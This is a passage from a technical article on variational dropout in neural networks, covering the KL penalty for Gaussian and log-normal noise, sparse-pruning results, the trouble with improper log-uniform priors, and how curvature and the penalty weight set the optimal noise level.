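KL = e⁻ᵘ Σ (uᵏ/k!)(1 + 1/3 + … + 1/(2k − 1)),

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At α = 1 the first four terms are 0.303, 0.101, 0.019 and 0.003, which already give 0.426 of the total 0.427.

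Gradient descent needs only the slope of the penalty, which is simpler:

dKL/d ln α = −x D(x), with x = 1/√(2α).

Here D(x) = exp(−x²) ∫₀ˣ exp(t²) dt is the Dawson function, which has accurate implementations in many programming languages. Hron and colleagues note that this gradient can replace both approximations. Nazarov and Burnaev rederived it and found that the slope of the 2017 formula is within 4 per cent of the exact one. The approximation is therefore a small source of error compared with the choice of prior. Hron and colleagues have a more basic objection to that choice.

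### The Gaussian and log-normal penalties compared

Under the same log-uniform prior, the penalties for Gaussian and log-normal noise contain the same undetermined constant, so they can be compared on one scale. If we choose the constant so that the Gaussian penalty is zero at infinite noise, the log-normal penalty is −½ ln α + 0.635 nats. The table gives the penalty for one weight in nats.

| α | Gaussian, exact | Gaussian, 2017 formula | Gaussian, 2015 polynomial | Log-normal |
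|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.933 | 2.939 | 2.926 | 2.938 |
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.431 | 0.389 | 0.635 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.026 | outside its range | −0.863 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 | outside its range | −1.667 |

At 10 per cent noise (α = 0.01), Gaussian and log-normal noise are almost interchangeable, because a Gaussian multiplier so close to 1 has a nearly Gaussian logarithm. At larger values, equal α no longer means equally strong noise, because α is the variance of the multiplier for Gaussian noise but the variance of the multiplier's logarithm for log-normal noise. A log-normal multiplier with α = 20, for example, has a variance of about 485 million rather than 20.

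The Gaussian penalty levels off because increasing noise that is already strong shifts ln|ε| without widening its distribution, as the previous section explained. The standard deviation of ln|ε| stays near 1.11, which corresponds to a factor of about 3 in the size of the weight. For log-normal noise, the standard deviation is √α, so it keeps growing as α increases. At α = 20 it is 4.47, which corresponds to a factor of nearly 90.

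The log-normal penalty always falls by 0.5 nats per unit increase in ln α. The Gaussian penalty falls at a rate of 0.51 nats per unit at α = 0.01, 0.36 at α = 1 and 0.025 at α = 20. For strong noise this rate is close to 1/(2α), so adding more noise can soon reduce the penalty very little.

Kingma and colleagues split the divergence behind the Gaussian penalty into one part for the weight's sign and another for its size. At α = 0.01 the noise almost never flips the sign, so the sign contributes ln 2, or 0.693 nats. At α = 1 the multiplier is negative 16 per cent of the time, and the sign contributes 0.256 of the penalty's 0.427 nats. At α = 20 the sign is close to random and contributes 0.016 nats. Log-normal noise never flips the sign, so its penalty includes the full 0.693 nats in every row of the table.

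### How training removes a weight

In sparse variational dropout, Molchanov and colleagues gave every weight its own α and removed the upper limit of 1. Kingma and colleagues had suggested a separate α per weight but reported no experiments with it. To train with very large α, Molchanov and colleagues also had to reduce the variance of the gradients.

If a weight does little for the predictions, training can lower the penalty by raising its α. With θ fixed, this would increase the noise variance αθ² and spoil the unit's output, so training also shrinks θ, fast enough that αθ² goes to zero even as α goes to infinity. The weight's distribution then collapses to a spike at zero.

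Molchanov and colleagues prove this for linear regression with α held fixed. With a single input, their solution reduces to

θ = θ₀/(1 + α),

where θ₀ is the ordinary least-squares weight. If θ₀ is 0.5, then at α = 1 the weight has a mean of 0.25 and a noise standard deviation of 0.25. At α = 1,000 the mean is 0.0005 and the standard deviation 0.016.

We can take this example further and find out which weights survive. Let G be the number of nats by which the noiseless weight θ₀ lowers the total data loss, compared with a weight of zero. Substituting the best θ for each α gives a loss, up to a constant, of

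G α/(1 + α) + KL(α).

Deleting the weight means letting α go to infinity, which gives a loss of G. Keeping it at a finite α reduces the data loss by G/(1 + α) but adds a penalty of KL(α), which lowers the total loss only if G is greater than (1 + α)KL(α). This product is about 3 at α = 0.01 and 0.85 at α = 1, and it falls towards ½ as α grows. A weight is therefore kept only if G is more than half a nat over the whole training set. For a general penalty weight β, the threshold is β/2.

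Above the threshold, more useful weights receive less noise. A weight that saves 10 nats gets α ≈ 0.06, and one that saves 1 nat gets α ≈ 1.8. In a network, the saving from one weight depends on all the others, so half a nat is only a rough threshold. Log-normal noise has no such threshold, because its penalty falls without limit as the noise grows.

In practice α never reaches infinity, so Molchanov and colleagues set a weight to zero when ln α exceeds 3, which corresponds to α above about 20, or a binary dropout rate above 0.95. At this threshold the remaining penalty is 0.025 nats, and in the regression example the weight saves only about 0.54 nats. They report that removing these weights usually doesn't reduce accuracy and that the network needs no further training.

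Nazarov and Burnaev used a much stricter pruning threshold of ln α = −½, at which the noise is 78 per cent of the weight's size, and retrained the network after pruning. When they varied both the threshold and the strength of the penalty, the penalty's strength had a much larger effect on how well the network kept its performance at a given size.

An older method, the relevance vector machine, removes inputs from linear models in a similar way. It fits a separate prior for each weight, and many of these priors shrink to a spike at zero. Sparse variational dropout keeps the prior fixed and fits the noise instead. Molchanov and colleagues argue that fixing the prior avoids the extra overfitting that can come from fitting it to the data.

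### The compression results of 2017

Molchanov and colleagues first tested their method on two small networks for recognising MNIST digits. LeNet-300-100 has two fully connected hidden layers and about 266,000 weights, while LeNet-5 is convolutional. They compared their method with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and retrains the rest, and with two more elaborate methods of the time. In the table, "reduction" is the original number of weights divided by the number left.

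| Method | LeNet-300-100 error | Reduction | LeNet-5 error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1.64% | 1 | 0.80% | 1 |
| Magnitude pruning | 1.59% | 12 | 0.77% | 12 |
| Dynamic network surgery | 1.99% | 56 | 0.91% | 111 |
| Soft weight sharing | 1.94% | 23 | 0.97% | 200 |
| Sparse variational dropout | 1.92% | 68 | 0.75% | 280 |

LeNet-300-100 kept about 3,900 weights, and its error rose by 0.28 percentage points. LeNet-5 kept one in 280 of its weights with no loss of accuracy.

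They then tested a larger convolutional network in the style of VGG, a family of deep image classifiers, with 13 convolutional and two fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10, the standard-size network had an error of 7.3 per cent both before and after a 48-fold reduction. Among the other sizes they tried, the best reduction was more than 65-fold without a loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they achieved reductions of up to 41-fold with a moderate loss of accuracy.

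These larger networks first had to be trained in the ordinary way, because when training started from random weights, the penalty removed many weights before they had become useful. When the labels were random, so that the network could fit them only by memorising, the penalty removed every weight.

The reductions are measured in weights, not in bytes or running time. A sparse network must also store the positions of its remaining weights, and Molchanov and colleagues did not measure the final file size. Removing scattered weights also does not reliably make a network faster. *Bayesian Sparsification Methods* similarly counted stored numbers, and found that a complex-valued VGG-16 could shrink about a hundredfold on CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy if it was retrained after pruning.

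### Where the method stands in recent comparisons

Variational dropout still appears in surveys of pruning. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists it among the Bayesian methods, and notes that removing whole neurons or channels speeds up a network, but removing individual weights often does not. New experiments tend to leave variational dropout out. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) uses LeNet-300-100 and a VGG-like network, as Molchanov and colleagues did, but compares its method with three others instead. *DADP* (2026) prunes VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and compares its results with those of magnitude pruning and two other methods, neither of which is variational dropout.

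Without direct tests, we can only compare the old figures with newer ones. For LeNet-300-100, *Exploring Vision Neural Network Pruning via Screening Methodology* (2025) reports an error of 1.51 per cent after removing 95.7 per cent of the weights, a 23-fold reduction. The 2017 network was about a third the size but made more errors, so neither result is clearly better.

The comparison is harder for VGG networks. The unpruned network in *DADP* had about twice the error of the one in 2017, so the training must have differed a good deal. In *DADP*, magnitude pruning removed 90 per cent of the weights of VGG-16 with no loss of accuracy, but removing 95 per cent lowered accuracy from 85.2 to 82.8 per cent. The 48-fold reduction of 2017 looks better, since it corresponds to removing 97.9 per cent of the weights.

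Other methods have since gone well beyond 65-fold, though with some loss of accuracy. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) trains each weight as a product of several factors. When accuracy was allowed to drop by up to 10 per cent, it reached a 1,014-fold reduction for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and 1,456-fold for another network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The 2017 figures for CIFAR-10 were obtained with no loss of accuracy, so these results don't show how far sparse variational dropout would get if the same drop were allowed.

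Large language models are usually pruned after they have been trained. *D^2Prune* (2026), for example, prunes models of up to 70 billion parameters using 128 samples of text, and compares its method with others of that kind. Sparse variational dropout is a poor fit for models of this size because it needs further training, with a noise level for every weight in addition to the weight itself, and its layers take twice as long to run during training as ordinary ones.

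*BMRS* (Wright, Igel and Selvan, 2024) puts log-normal noise on whole neurons or filters and removes a neuron or filter when a Bayesian comparison favours the model without it, so one version needs no tuned threshold. *BARNN* (2025) applies variational dropout to sequence models, with noise levels that change from step to step. It replaces the log-uniform prior but still requires that the KL divergence not depend on the underlying weights.

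## Choosing the prior and fixing the unknown constant

The log-normal and Gaussian penalties both contain an undetermined constant C. It doesn't affect training, but we need its value to measure the information in the weights. If we use the log-uniform prior over its full range, C is infinite because the prior's total mass is infinite. Several groups have tried to fix this by restricting the prior to a finite range or by replacing it.

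### Where the infinity comes from

Suppose that ln|w| can lie only in an interval of length L, and that we know the weight's sign. A flat density over the interval must equal 1/L for the total probability to be 1. For log-normal noise well inside the interval, the penalty is then

KL = ln L − ½ ln(2πeα),

so C contains ln L. The log-uniform prior is the limit as L goes to infinity, and ln L goes to infinity with it. It remains true that −½ Σ ln αᵢ + C is at least as large as I(w; D) on average, but only because every finite number is below infinity. Achille and Soatto call the constant "arbitrary" and acknowledge that this prior makes their bound on test error "vacuous".

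For a single weight, ln L grows slowly with L. It is 3.00 nats for an interval of length 20 and 5.17 nats for the whole range of positive single-precision numbers, whose length is about 176. But the difference of 2.17 nats applies to every weight, so in a network with a million weights it adds up to 2.17 million nats, about 19 times the information in fifty thousand random labels from ten classes. The choice of range can therefore affect the total far more than what the network has memorised.

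### Infinite noise as the only optimum

With log-normal noise, the infinite constant also undermines the training objective. Neklyudov and colleagues write the divergence as C − ½ ln α with C = +∞, which is infinite for every finite α. But as α goes to infinity, the log-normal distribution spreads out into the log-uniform prior, and the divergence becomes zero. The total loss is therefore infinite except at infinite noise, so the only global optimum is a network that has learned nothing from its data.

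Programs replace C with a finite number, but the best solution is still infinite noise, as in the earlier example of a classifier that guesses uniformly.

The argument requires the data loss to stay finite at infinite noise. Neklyudov and colleagues state that the data loss is bounded for any noise, which is too strong, because very large random activations can make a network confidently wrong and cross-entropy has no upper limit. But training can also set the weights that follow the noise to zero. This keeps the data loss finite, which is enough for the argument.

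Gaussian noise avoids the problem because its penalty levels off. Subtracting the level it reaches at infinite noise leaves a penalty that is finite and never negative, but the subtracted part is still a real divergence. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) gives the Gaussian penalty with its constant written out. If the prior covers both signs and an interval of length L for ln|w|, the level at infinite noise is ln(2L) − 2.05, ignoring the small probability that the weight falls outside the range. For L = 20 this is 1.63 nats per weight, which the usual formulas leave out.

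### Cutting the prior and the noise to an interval

Neklyudov and colleagues make the prior proper by restricting it to an interval [a, b] on the logarithmic scale. They truncate the noise distribution to the same interval, because the divergence would be infinite if the noisy value could fall where the prior has zero probability.

Let m and α be the mean and variance of the logarithm before the cut. The two limits, measured in standard deviations from the mean, are

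A = (a − m)/√α and B = (b − m)/√α.

Let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and let Z = Φ(B) − Φ(A), the share of the original distribution that lies inside the interval. The divergence from a uniform distribution is ln(b − a) minus the entropy of the truncated normal distribution, which gives

KL = ln(b − a) − ½ ln(2πeα) − ln Z − [Aφ(A) − Bφ(B)]/(2Z).

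When the noise is weak and far from both ends of the interval, Z is almost 1 and the last two terms vanish. With an interval of length 20 and α = 0.01, the remaining terms give 3.00 − 1.42 + 2.30 = 3.88 nats. The table compares this short formula with the full one for a weight in the middle of the interval.

| α | Short formula (nats) | Full formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
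| 10 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 100 | −0.73 | 0.01 |

The full penalty approaches zero as the noise grows and never becomes negative. Because the penalty no longer falls without limit, training can keep the noise finite for a weight that improves the predictions enough.

The result still depends on the length of the interval. At α = 0.01 the penalty is 3.19 nats for a length of 10, 3.88 for 20, 4.57 for 40 and 6.05 for the single-precision range. Each doubling of the length adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. These figures assume that the sign is known. A prior that gives each sign a probability of one half adds ln 2, which raises the penalty for a length of 20 to 4.57 nats.

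The penalty now also depends on the weight's size, but only near the ends of the interval. If m lies exactly at one end, the cut removes half of the distribution. The remaining half is more concentrated, which raises the penalty by 0.69 nats.

A proper prior also lets us split the penalty into information and mismatch. Suppose that the logarithm of a positive weight varies across training sets with a normal distribution of variance 1, centred in the interval. By the formula for a Gaussian channel, the weight holds 2.31 nats about the data at α = 0.01. The other 1.57 nats of the penalty come from the mismatch between a normal distribution and a flat prior of length 20. A narrower interval would reduce the mismatch, but we have to choose it before seeing the training data.

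### Pruning whole neurons

Neklyudov and colleagues used the truncated prior for structured Bayesian pruning, a method that removes whole neurons or convolutional filters instead of single weights. They multiply the output of each neuron or filter by its own noise variable and set a = −20 and b = 0. The noise then lies between about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 1, so it can't amplify a signal. They report that changing a had little effect. This is expected when the noise is weak, because a then affects the formula only through the constant ln(b − a).

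Training adjusts both the centre and the variance of the noise. The method then removes every neuron whose noise has a mean smaller than its standard deviation. If the noise has spread out to match the prior exactly, its mean is 0.05, a third of its standard deviation of 0.15, so the neuron is removed.

In a fully connected network for MNIST digits, the method reduced the 784 inputs to 245 and the two hidden layers from 500 and 300 neurons to 160 and 55. The error was 1.55 per cent, compared with 1.54 before pruning. The pruned network needed 11 times fewer arithmetic operations, and it ran 2.3 times faster on an ordinary processor but only 1.08 times faster on a graphics processor. A small convolutional network ran 5.4 times faster on an ordinary processor after pruning, and its error rose from 0.80 to 0.86 per cent.

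The advantage of structured pruning over sparse variational dropout almost disappeared on a larger VGG-like network for CIFAR-10 images. Structured pruning made the network 2.7 times faster on an ordinary processor, with an error of 7.5 per cent, while sparse variational dropout made it 2.5 times faster, with an error of 7.2 per cent.

These experiments show that the truncated penalty works for compression, but they do not give a bound on I(w; D). The penalty covers only the noise variables and does not limit how much information the ordinary weights can store.

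### The missing posterior

Hron and colleagues object to the log-uniform prior for a different reason. They prove that under this prior, the Bayesian posterior that variational inference is supposed to approximate usually does not exist. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability the network assigns to the training labels.

The proof concerns a single weight w near zero. The prior density c/|w| has infinite mass in any interval around zero. If the likelihood is continuous and non-zero at w = 0, it stays above some positive number r in a small enough interval around zero. The product of prior and likelihood is then at least rc/|w| in that interval, so its mass is also infinite and no constant can scale the total to 1. Standard networks meet the condition, since setting one weight to zero rarely makes the data impossible.

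Their example is a logistic regression with one weight, which gives the label y = 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) when the input is 1. After one observation of that label, the product of the likelihood and the prior has infinite mass near w = 0, where the likelihood is about one half and the prior grows as 1/|w|. The product also has infinite mass at large positive w, where the likelihood approaches 1 and the prior falls only as 1/w.

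Cutting the prior to an interval makes the posterior proper, but Hron and colleagues show that the result can depend heavily on the cut. If |w| lies between eᵃ and eᵇ, with a very negative and b fairly large, the posterior mean in this example is close to

(eᵇ − ln 4)/(b − a).

For a = −10 and b = 2 the mean is 0.50. Lowering a to −100 reduces it to 0.06, while raising b to 10 instead increases it to about 1,100. As the interval widens towards the full log-uniform prior, the limit depends on how fast each end moves:

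- If b = ln ln|a|, so that the lower end moves much faster, the mean tends to zero.
- If a = b − eᵇ/c, the mean tends to c, which can be any positive number.
- If a = −b, the mean grows without limit.

The symmetric case is like switching to a larger floating-point format. With the single-precision range, the posterior mean after one observation is about 2 × 10³⁶, so the limits of computer arithmetic are not a harmless default.

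The upper end matters so much here because a single observation of y = 1 puts no upper limit on w. If the data include both labels at the same input, the likelihood falls off in both directions, and only the mass near zero is a problem. This mass grows only in proportion to |a|, so strong evidence easily outweighs it. Suppose that values within about 10 per cent of some best weight improve the fit by 20 nats over a weight of zero. The region near zero would then hold half the posterior only if a were about −60 million, whereas in single precision a is about −87. But if the improvement were only 5 nats, the single-precision prior would put most of the posterior near zero. Variational dropout would keep such a weight, since its threshold is about half a nat.

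Hron and colleagues conclude that neither Bayesian inference nor the description-length argument can explain why variational dropout produces sparse networks. The noise levels that variational dropout learns do not represent uncertainty about the weights, as they usually would, and the method may overfit.

The second objection concerns noise that several weights share, as in the version of variational dropout that follows ordinary dropout most closely. All the weights leaving an input then move together along a line. A prior with a density over the weights gives that line zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite even if the prior is proper. Structured pruning instead puts the prior on the shared noise variable, but then the weights themselves have no penalty.

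### Doing without a posterior

This criticism applies less to Achille and Soatto, because they define q(w|D) as the distribution of weights that training produces, not as an approximation to a posterior. The identity that makes the average KL divergence an upper bound on I(w; D) doesn't use Bayes' rule, but it does need a proper prior, so the problem of the infinite constant remains. Asked about this, they agree that one could use a finite interval, and they suggest Gaussian distributions as a simpler option. They keep the log-uniform prior because it simplifies the theory and, in their view, matches how networks behave.

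Hron and colleagues instead treat the loss as penalised maximum likelihood, fitting the data with an added penalty for precise weights. The Gaussian penalty depends only on θ²/(2σ²), where θ is the weight's mean and σ² = αθ² is its variance, and always increases with this ratio. It therefore pushes the means towards zero and the noise up, while the data loss pushes the other way. Because this interpretation doesn't involve a posterior, one may multiply the penalty by any positive β. However, neither β = 1 nor the learned noise then has a Bayesian justification.

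This reading also helps explain how the method can work even though the exact posterior is so badly behaved. Finding the most probable weights under the log-uniform prior would mean minimising the data loss plus Σ ln|wⱼ|, which falls to minus infinity when any weight reaches zero. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) instead treats variational dropout as a form of adaptive dropout and describes how to compute its effective penalty on the weights numerically.

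For linear regression with one input and unit error variance, we can work out the shape of such a penalty by hand. Noise adds ½sαθ² to the data loss, where s is the sum of the squared inputs. Choosing the α that minimises this term plus the KL penalty leaves a function of θ alone. The function is finite at zero and close to √s·|θ| for small weights, and it grows like ln|θ| for large ones. Near zero it has the same form as the penalty of the lasso, a standard non-Bayesian method that sets many weights to exactly zero. Hron and colleagues also classify variational dropout as non-Bayesian.

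The choice of parameter for the noise also matters. Hron and colleagues noted in 2017 that training with θ and σ can reach the minimum of the penalty by setting θ to zero, while training with θ and α can only approach it as α goes to infinity. They suggest that this may partly explain why Molchanov and colleagues, who trained with σ, obtained much sparser networks than Kingma and colleagues reported.

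### Hierarchical and fitted priors

Another approach is to keep the Bayesian framework and change the prior. A hierarchical prior gives each weight a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a random scale z, which has a prior of its own. Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, show that a log-uniform prior on z gives the weight a log-uniform prior too, with the same infinite mass. They also use a half-Cauchy prior on z, with density proportional to 1/(1 + (z/s)²), where s sets the typical scale.

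The result is the horseshoe prior, which has a sharp peak at zero that favours removing weights and heavy tails that barely shrink large weights. Unlike the log-uniform prior, which is a limiting case of this family, it has finite total mass. Louizos and colleagues give the scales log-normal distributions, for which the KL divergence again has a closed formula. Hron and colleagues regard this as promising progress.

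Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (*Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, 2018) proposed the Gaussian prior with fitted variance described earlier, which gives a penalty of ½ ln(1 + 1/α). Both the prior and the posterior are proper for any given variance. They compared this method with sparse variational dropout over five random starts.

| Network | Prior | Error | Reduction in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
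| LeNet-5, MNIST | Log-uniform | 0.81% | 136 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Fitted Gaussian | 0.76% | 132 |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | Log-uniform | 8.08% | 38 |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | Fitted Gaussian | 7.75% | 34 |

The fitted Gaussian prior produced slightly fewer errors and slightly less compression than the log-uniform prior on both networks, as one would expect from a somewhat weaker penalty. At α = 1, the penalty falls by 0.25 nats per unit of ln α with the fitted prior and by 0.36 with the log-uniform prior. The two rates nearly agree for very weak and very strong noise.

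Kharitonov and colleagues also put a gamma distribution on the inverse of the prior's variance, which adds adjustable parameters. The log-uniform prior is again a limiting case of their model. Changing one of these parameters took the VGG-like network from a 52-fold reduction with an error of 7.46 per cent to a 136-fold reduction with 7.94 per cent. The 52-fold reduction has a lower error than either VGG-like result in the table. The 136-fold reduction removes far more weights, but its error is slightly above the 7.75 per cent of the fitted Gaussian prior.

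*Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2018) describes a closely related method. It gives the variance a uniform prior over a wide interval and uses a single best value for it, which leads to the same penalty, ½ ln(1 + 1/α). The gains over variational dropout were larger. In the widest MNIST network, the error was 1.45 per cent, against 1.63 per cent for variational dropout. On CIFAR-10 it was 38.5 per cent against 42.6 per cent, in networks that were weak by the standards of the time. LeNet-300-100 shrank 81-fold with an error of 1.76 per cent, against 68-fold and 1.94 per cent for variational dropout.

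Liu and colleagues attribute these gains to having a proper prior, but this is doubtful because gradient descent depends only on the slope of the penalty, not on whether the prior has finite mass. Kharitonov and colleagues used the same penalty and saw only small differences, so the larger gains may come from other details of training.

Their claim to have a well-posed divergence also has a gap, because the infinite constant has moved from the weights to the variances. They state that the divergence between the single value of the variance and its uniform prior is the logarithm of the interval's length, but it is infinite, since a single exact value has an entropy of minus infinity.

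If the weights are sent as a message, the message length computed with a fitted prior leaves out the information needed to tell the receiver which prior to use. At α = 0.01, the fitted Gaussian prior gives 2.31 nats per weight, while a fixed log-uniform prior of length 20 with both signs gives 4.57. The fitted prior gives a lower figure because it already contains the approximate size of the trained weight.

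More recent replacements for the log-uniform prior are also more useful for training than for measurement. *Neural Variational Dropout Processes* (2025) abandons that prior partly because of the infinite divergence. The method learns from many small tasks, and its prior for each task depends on all of that task's data. *BARNN* builds its prior from a mixture of the model's own weight distributions.

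*Flowing with Confidence* (2026) uses a Gaussian prior with mean zero and a penalty that depends on the noise but not on the weight θ. This is possible only if the prior's variance is proportional to θ², so the prior changes with the weight. The penalty is smallest when the noise variance α equals p/(1 − p), where p is chosen in advance. It therefore pulls α towards the noise variance of ordinary dropout at rate p, rather than towards infinity.

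### A prior for each purpose

If the penalty only has to improve training, the constant doesn't matter, and neither does whether a posterior exists. With Gaussian noise, the log-uniform prior and the fitted Gaussian prior both work and give similar results at the same β. Log-normal noise needs the truncated prior or an upper limit on α.

Reporting the penalty in nats requires a proper prior, and the number means little without a description of that prior. The table gives the penalty in nats for log-normal noise with α = 0.01 on two weights of very different size. All the priors cover both signs, and the intervals contain both weights.

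| Prior | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.0005 | Fixed before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, length 10 | 3.88 | 3.88 | Yes |
| Log-uniform, length 20 | 4.57 | 4.57 | Yes |
| Log-uniform, single-precision range | 6.75 | 6.75 | Yes |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 2.63 | 9.41 | Yes |
| Gaussian, variance fitted to each weight | 2.31 | 2.31 | No |

The truncated log-uniform prior is a reasonable choice when weights differ widely in size. The length L of its interval cancels when comparing two training runs of the same network, as long as the noise stays away from the ends of the interval, but not when comparing networks with different numbers of weights, because each additional weight adds another ln L.

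A fixed Gaussian prior can give a lower penalty if its variance suits the weights, but it suits Gaussian noise better than log-normal noise. A Gaussian weight with a mean near zero can match such a prior almost exactly if its noise is large enough. A log-normal weight can't, because it never changes sign and its logarithm stays centred near the logarithm of the trained value. For the weight of 0.0005, the lowest possible penalty with log-normal noise and a Gaussian prior of variance 1 is 7.6 nats, at α close to 1.

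A guarantee about performance on new data requires a finite divergence from a prior that does not depend on the training set. A fixed Gaussian, a horseshoe prior with fixed parameters or a truncated log-uniform prior can meet this condition. Priors fitted to the trained weights don't, even when they give the best compression, unless the guarantee also includes a penalty for the fitting.

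## How the penalty weight and the curvature of the loss set the noise

More noise lowers the penalty but raises the data loss, so the best noise level for a weight balances these two effects. Near a minimum of the loss, this level depends only on the penalty weight β, the size of the weight and the curvature of the loss. The curvature measures how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value.

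### The optimal noise

Let ŵ be a minimum of the cross-entropy L, summed over the training set, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L at that point, called the Hessian. Its diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along weight i. Log-normal noise shifts ln|wᵢ| by a random amount uᵢ with variance αᵢ, which moves the weight itself by about ŵᵢuᵢ. The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so to second order

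L ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ ŵᵢŵⱼHᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ.

The next step is to average over the noise. The shifts are independent, and for weak noise we can ignore their small mean of −αᵢ/2. Products of different shifts then average to zero, and uᵢ² averages to αᵢ. With the penalty added, the loss is

L(ŵ) + ½ Σ αᵢŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ − (β/2) Σ ln αᵢ.

Its derivative with respect to αᵢ is ½ŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ − β/(2αᵢ), which is zero when

αᵢ = β/(ŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ).

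For a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 400, ŵ²H is 100. At β = 1 the best noise variance is therefore 0.01, so the noise is about 10 per cent of the weight and the score is 2.30 nats.

Achille and Soatto derive the formula in the same way but leave out the factor ½ in the expansion, so their α is half as large, or 0.005 in this example. This raises every score by 0.35 nats and does not affect comparisons between networks of the same size.

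The formula overstates the noise for weights that have little effect on the loss. If the loss is exactly quadratic in w, log-normal noise raises the loss by ½ŵ²H(exp(α) − 1), and the best α solves α exp(α) = β/(ŵ²H). When the right-hand side is 0.01, α is 0.0099, almost the same as the formula gives. When it is 1, α is 0.57, and when it is 100, α is only 3.4.

The formula also can't hold for every weight of a large network at β = 1. At the optimum, the noise in each weight raises the data loss by β/2. With a million weights and fifty thousand examples, this adds up to half a million nats, or 10 nats per example, whereas guessing uniformly among ten labels gives a loss of only 2.30 nats per example. At β = 0.001 the increase is 0.01 nats per example, and the approximation is much more plausible.

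### The effect of β and of more data

The score of each weight at its optimal noise is

−½ ln αᵢ = ½ ln(ŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ) − ½ ln β.

In the example, raising β from 1 to 4 increases α from 0.01 to 0.04 and lowers the score from 3.32 to 2.32 bits. Every other weight also loses exactly one bit, however important it is, as long as the centres of the weights stay fixed. During training the centres also move, and near β = 1 a network can abruptly stop fitting random labels.

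The summed loss curves more sharply as the number of examples N grows. If the average curvature per example is h, then Hᵢᵢ = Nh, and the score contains the term ½ ln N. Quadrupling N adds one bit per weight, and multiplying it by 100 adds one decimal digit. A program that averages the loss over the examples must also divide the penalty by N, or the effective β is N times too large.

In real networks the average curvature can also change with the dataset size N. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured how far they could move the weights of image classifiers in random directions before the average training loss passed 0.1. They scaled each perturbation to the size of the weights it affected. The distance shrank in proportion to N^−0.18 for a fully connected network on MNIST and N^−0.34 on CIFAR-10, whereas it would not depend on N if the average curvature were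 constant. If the loss is roughly quadratic, the score per weight on MNIST would grow as 0.68 ln N rather than 0.5 ln N. They found no such power law in two smaller problems, one of them modular arithmetic.

### Flat minima and the bound on information

Summing the scores of all K weights gives

½ Σ [ln ŵᵢ² + ln Hᵢᵢ − ln β].

An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. Applying this rule to the squared weights and to the curvatures separately gives

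score ≤ (K/2)[ln ‖ŵ‖² + ln tr H − ln(K²β)],

where ‖ŵ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and tr H, the trace, is the sum of the curvatures. Among minima with similar ‖ŵ‖², flatter ones therefore have a lower bound on the precision they need. Achille and Soatto credit the underlying idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who suggested in 1997 that weights at a flat minimum need less precision.

This is Proposition 4.3 of Achille and Soatto, with the missing ½ restored. They write the last term as ln(K²β/2). Both printed statements of the proposition also multiply that term by an extra K, though the last line of the proof does not. For a million weights, each with value 0.5 and curvature 400, the correct bound at β = 1 is 2.30 million nats, which equals the exact score. With the extra K, it would be about minus 13 trillion nats.

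The bound can be loose when weights differ in size. For two weights of 0.5 and 0.0005, both with a curvature of 400, the score is −2.30 nats and the bound is 3.91 nats. The bound applies to the score, not to I(w; D), because it leaves out the constant C. With a log-uniform prior of length 20 that covers both signs, C adds 2.27 nats per weight.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, object that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the flatness of a minimum without changing what the network computes. Multiplying the weights into a layer by a and dividing the weights out of it by a divides the curvature for the incoming weights by a² and multiplies the curvature for the outgoing weights by a². The table shows one incoming and one outgoing weight for a = 0.1.

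| Weight | Value | Curvature H | ŵ²H | α at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming, before | 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Incoming, after | 0.05 | 40,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Outgoing, before | 2 | 25 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Outgoing, after | 20 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.01 |

The trace of these two curvatures rises from 425 to about 40,000, and a smaller a would raise it further. Using the volume of the surrounding low-loss region instead doesn't help, since that volume is infinite at every minimum. Dinh and colleagues prove this by showing that repeated rescaling produces infinitely many separate copies of the same small region.

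Multiplicative noise avoids this problem, because the optimal α depends only on ŵ²H, which rescaling leaves unchanged. The flat-minima bound loses this advantage by separating the weights from the curvatures. For the two weights in the table, the exact score is 4.61 nats throughout, but the bound rises from 6.1 to 15.2. Applying the rule about averages to the products ŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ gives a bound that rescaling can't change:

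score ≤ (K/2) ln[Σ ŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ/(Kβ)].

The right-hand side is also the best score achievable when all the weights share one noise level.

Dinh and colleagues make a broader objection that multiplicative noise does not resolve. A one-to-one change of parameters leaves the set of possible networks the same but can turn a sharp minimum into a flat one. Suppose a program stores w + 10 instead of w and subtracts 10 before each use. The weight of 0.5 is then stored as 10.5 with the same curvature, so its score rises from 2.30 to 5.35 nats.

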